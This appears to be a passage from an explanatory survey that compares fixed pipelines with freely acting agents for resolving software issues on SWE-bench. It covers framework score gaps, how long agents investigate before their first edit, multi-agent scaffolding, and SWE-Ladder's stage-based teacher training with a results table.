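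The trend is less consistent than the three gaps make it look. The last row compares a different pair of frameworks. A third framework, EPAM-AI, resolved 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent, so the widest gap for that model was much larger than 3.8 points. Scores near 80% also leave less room for systems to differ, especially if some of the remaining tasks have unfair tests. None of these frameworks is a fixed pipeline like Agentless. The best evidence on fixed pipelines is the earlier GPT-5 comparison from *CONTEXTBENCH*, in which Agentless resolved almost as many issues as a simple agent that edits freely.

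Strong models may need fixed stages less because they already investigate before they edit. Across the 19 agents in the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, those that waited longer before their first edit resolved more issues (a correlation of 0.68). An agent with Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps, while one with the much older Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately. The correlation doesn't prove that waiting helps, because better models might both wait longer and resolve more issues.

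In one example, two models used SWE-agent to fix a one-line Django bug in about the same number of steps. Claude 4 Sonnet explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. A pipeline would have given GPT-4 some of the structure that Claude 4 Sonnet followed without one.

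Some recent systems still gain from dividing the work. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) presents iCAT-Agent, which has separate agents for exploring, editing and validating. The agents exchange messages instead of sharing one long record, and the system explores more deeply when an issue is ambiguous. It resolved more issues than every system it was compared with on the same model. The researchers argue that separating the agents reduces overfitting, because the agent that checks a patch doesn't share all the assumptions of the one that wrote it. This division is more flexible than a fixed pipeline, and it seems to help because it manages information well. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, argues that the choice between pipelines and agents matters partly because it determines what the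 model knows about the code and how it uses that knowledge.

The stages can also help train an agent that will later work freely. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) argues that a fixed pipeline limits exploration, so it uses localization, reproduction and patching only to organize training. As the agent works through an issue, a simple program labels each step with one of these stages. A second copy of the model, the teacher, is given part of the known solution and indicates which words it would have chosen at that step. In the localization phase of training, the teacher gets only the files and lines that changed. In the reproduction phase, it gets the tests that expose the bug, and it gets the finished patch only in the last phase. Throughout training, the agent is also rewarded when its final patch passes the tests.

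The researchers trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading systems, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Reward for passing tests only | 10.4% |
| Reward, with a teacher that always sees the whole patch | 12.4% |
| Reward, with all three stages taught at once | 12.4% |
| Reward, with the stages in reverse order | 11.4% |
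| Reward, with localization, then reproduction, then patching | 16.4% |

Showing the teacher the whole patch made the agent less likely to rerun its reproduction script successfully after its last edit. The rate fell from 22.6% to 16.2%, whereas with the stages in order it rose to 30.0%. A teacher that has already seen the patch may favour editing over investigating, and an agent that learns this habit is less likely to notice that its own patch doesn't work.

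Leaving out localization reduced the final result the most, from 16.4% to 11.2%, compared with 13.2% without reproduction and 14.0% without patching. The differences are small and come from a small model, but they suggest that learning to find the fault can help an agent even when it can edit anywhere.
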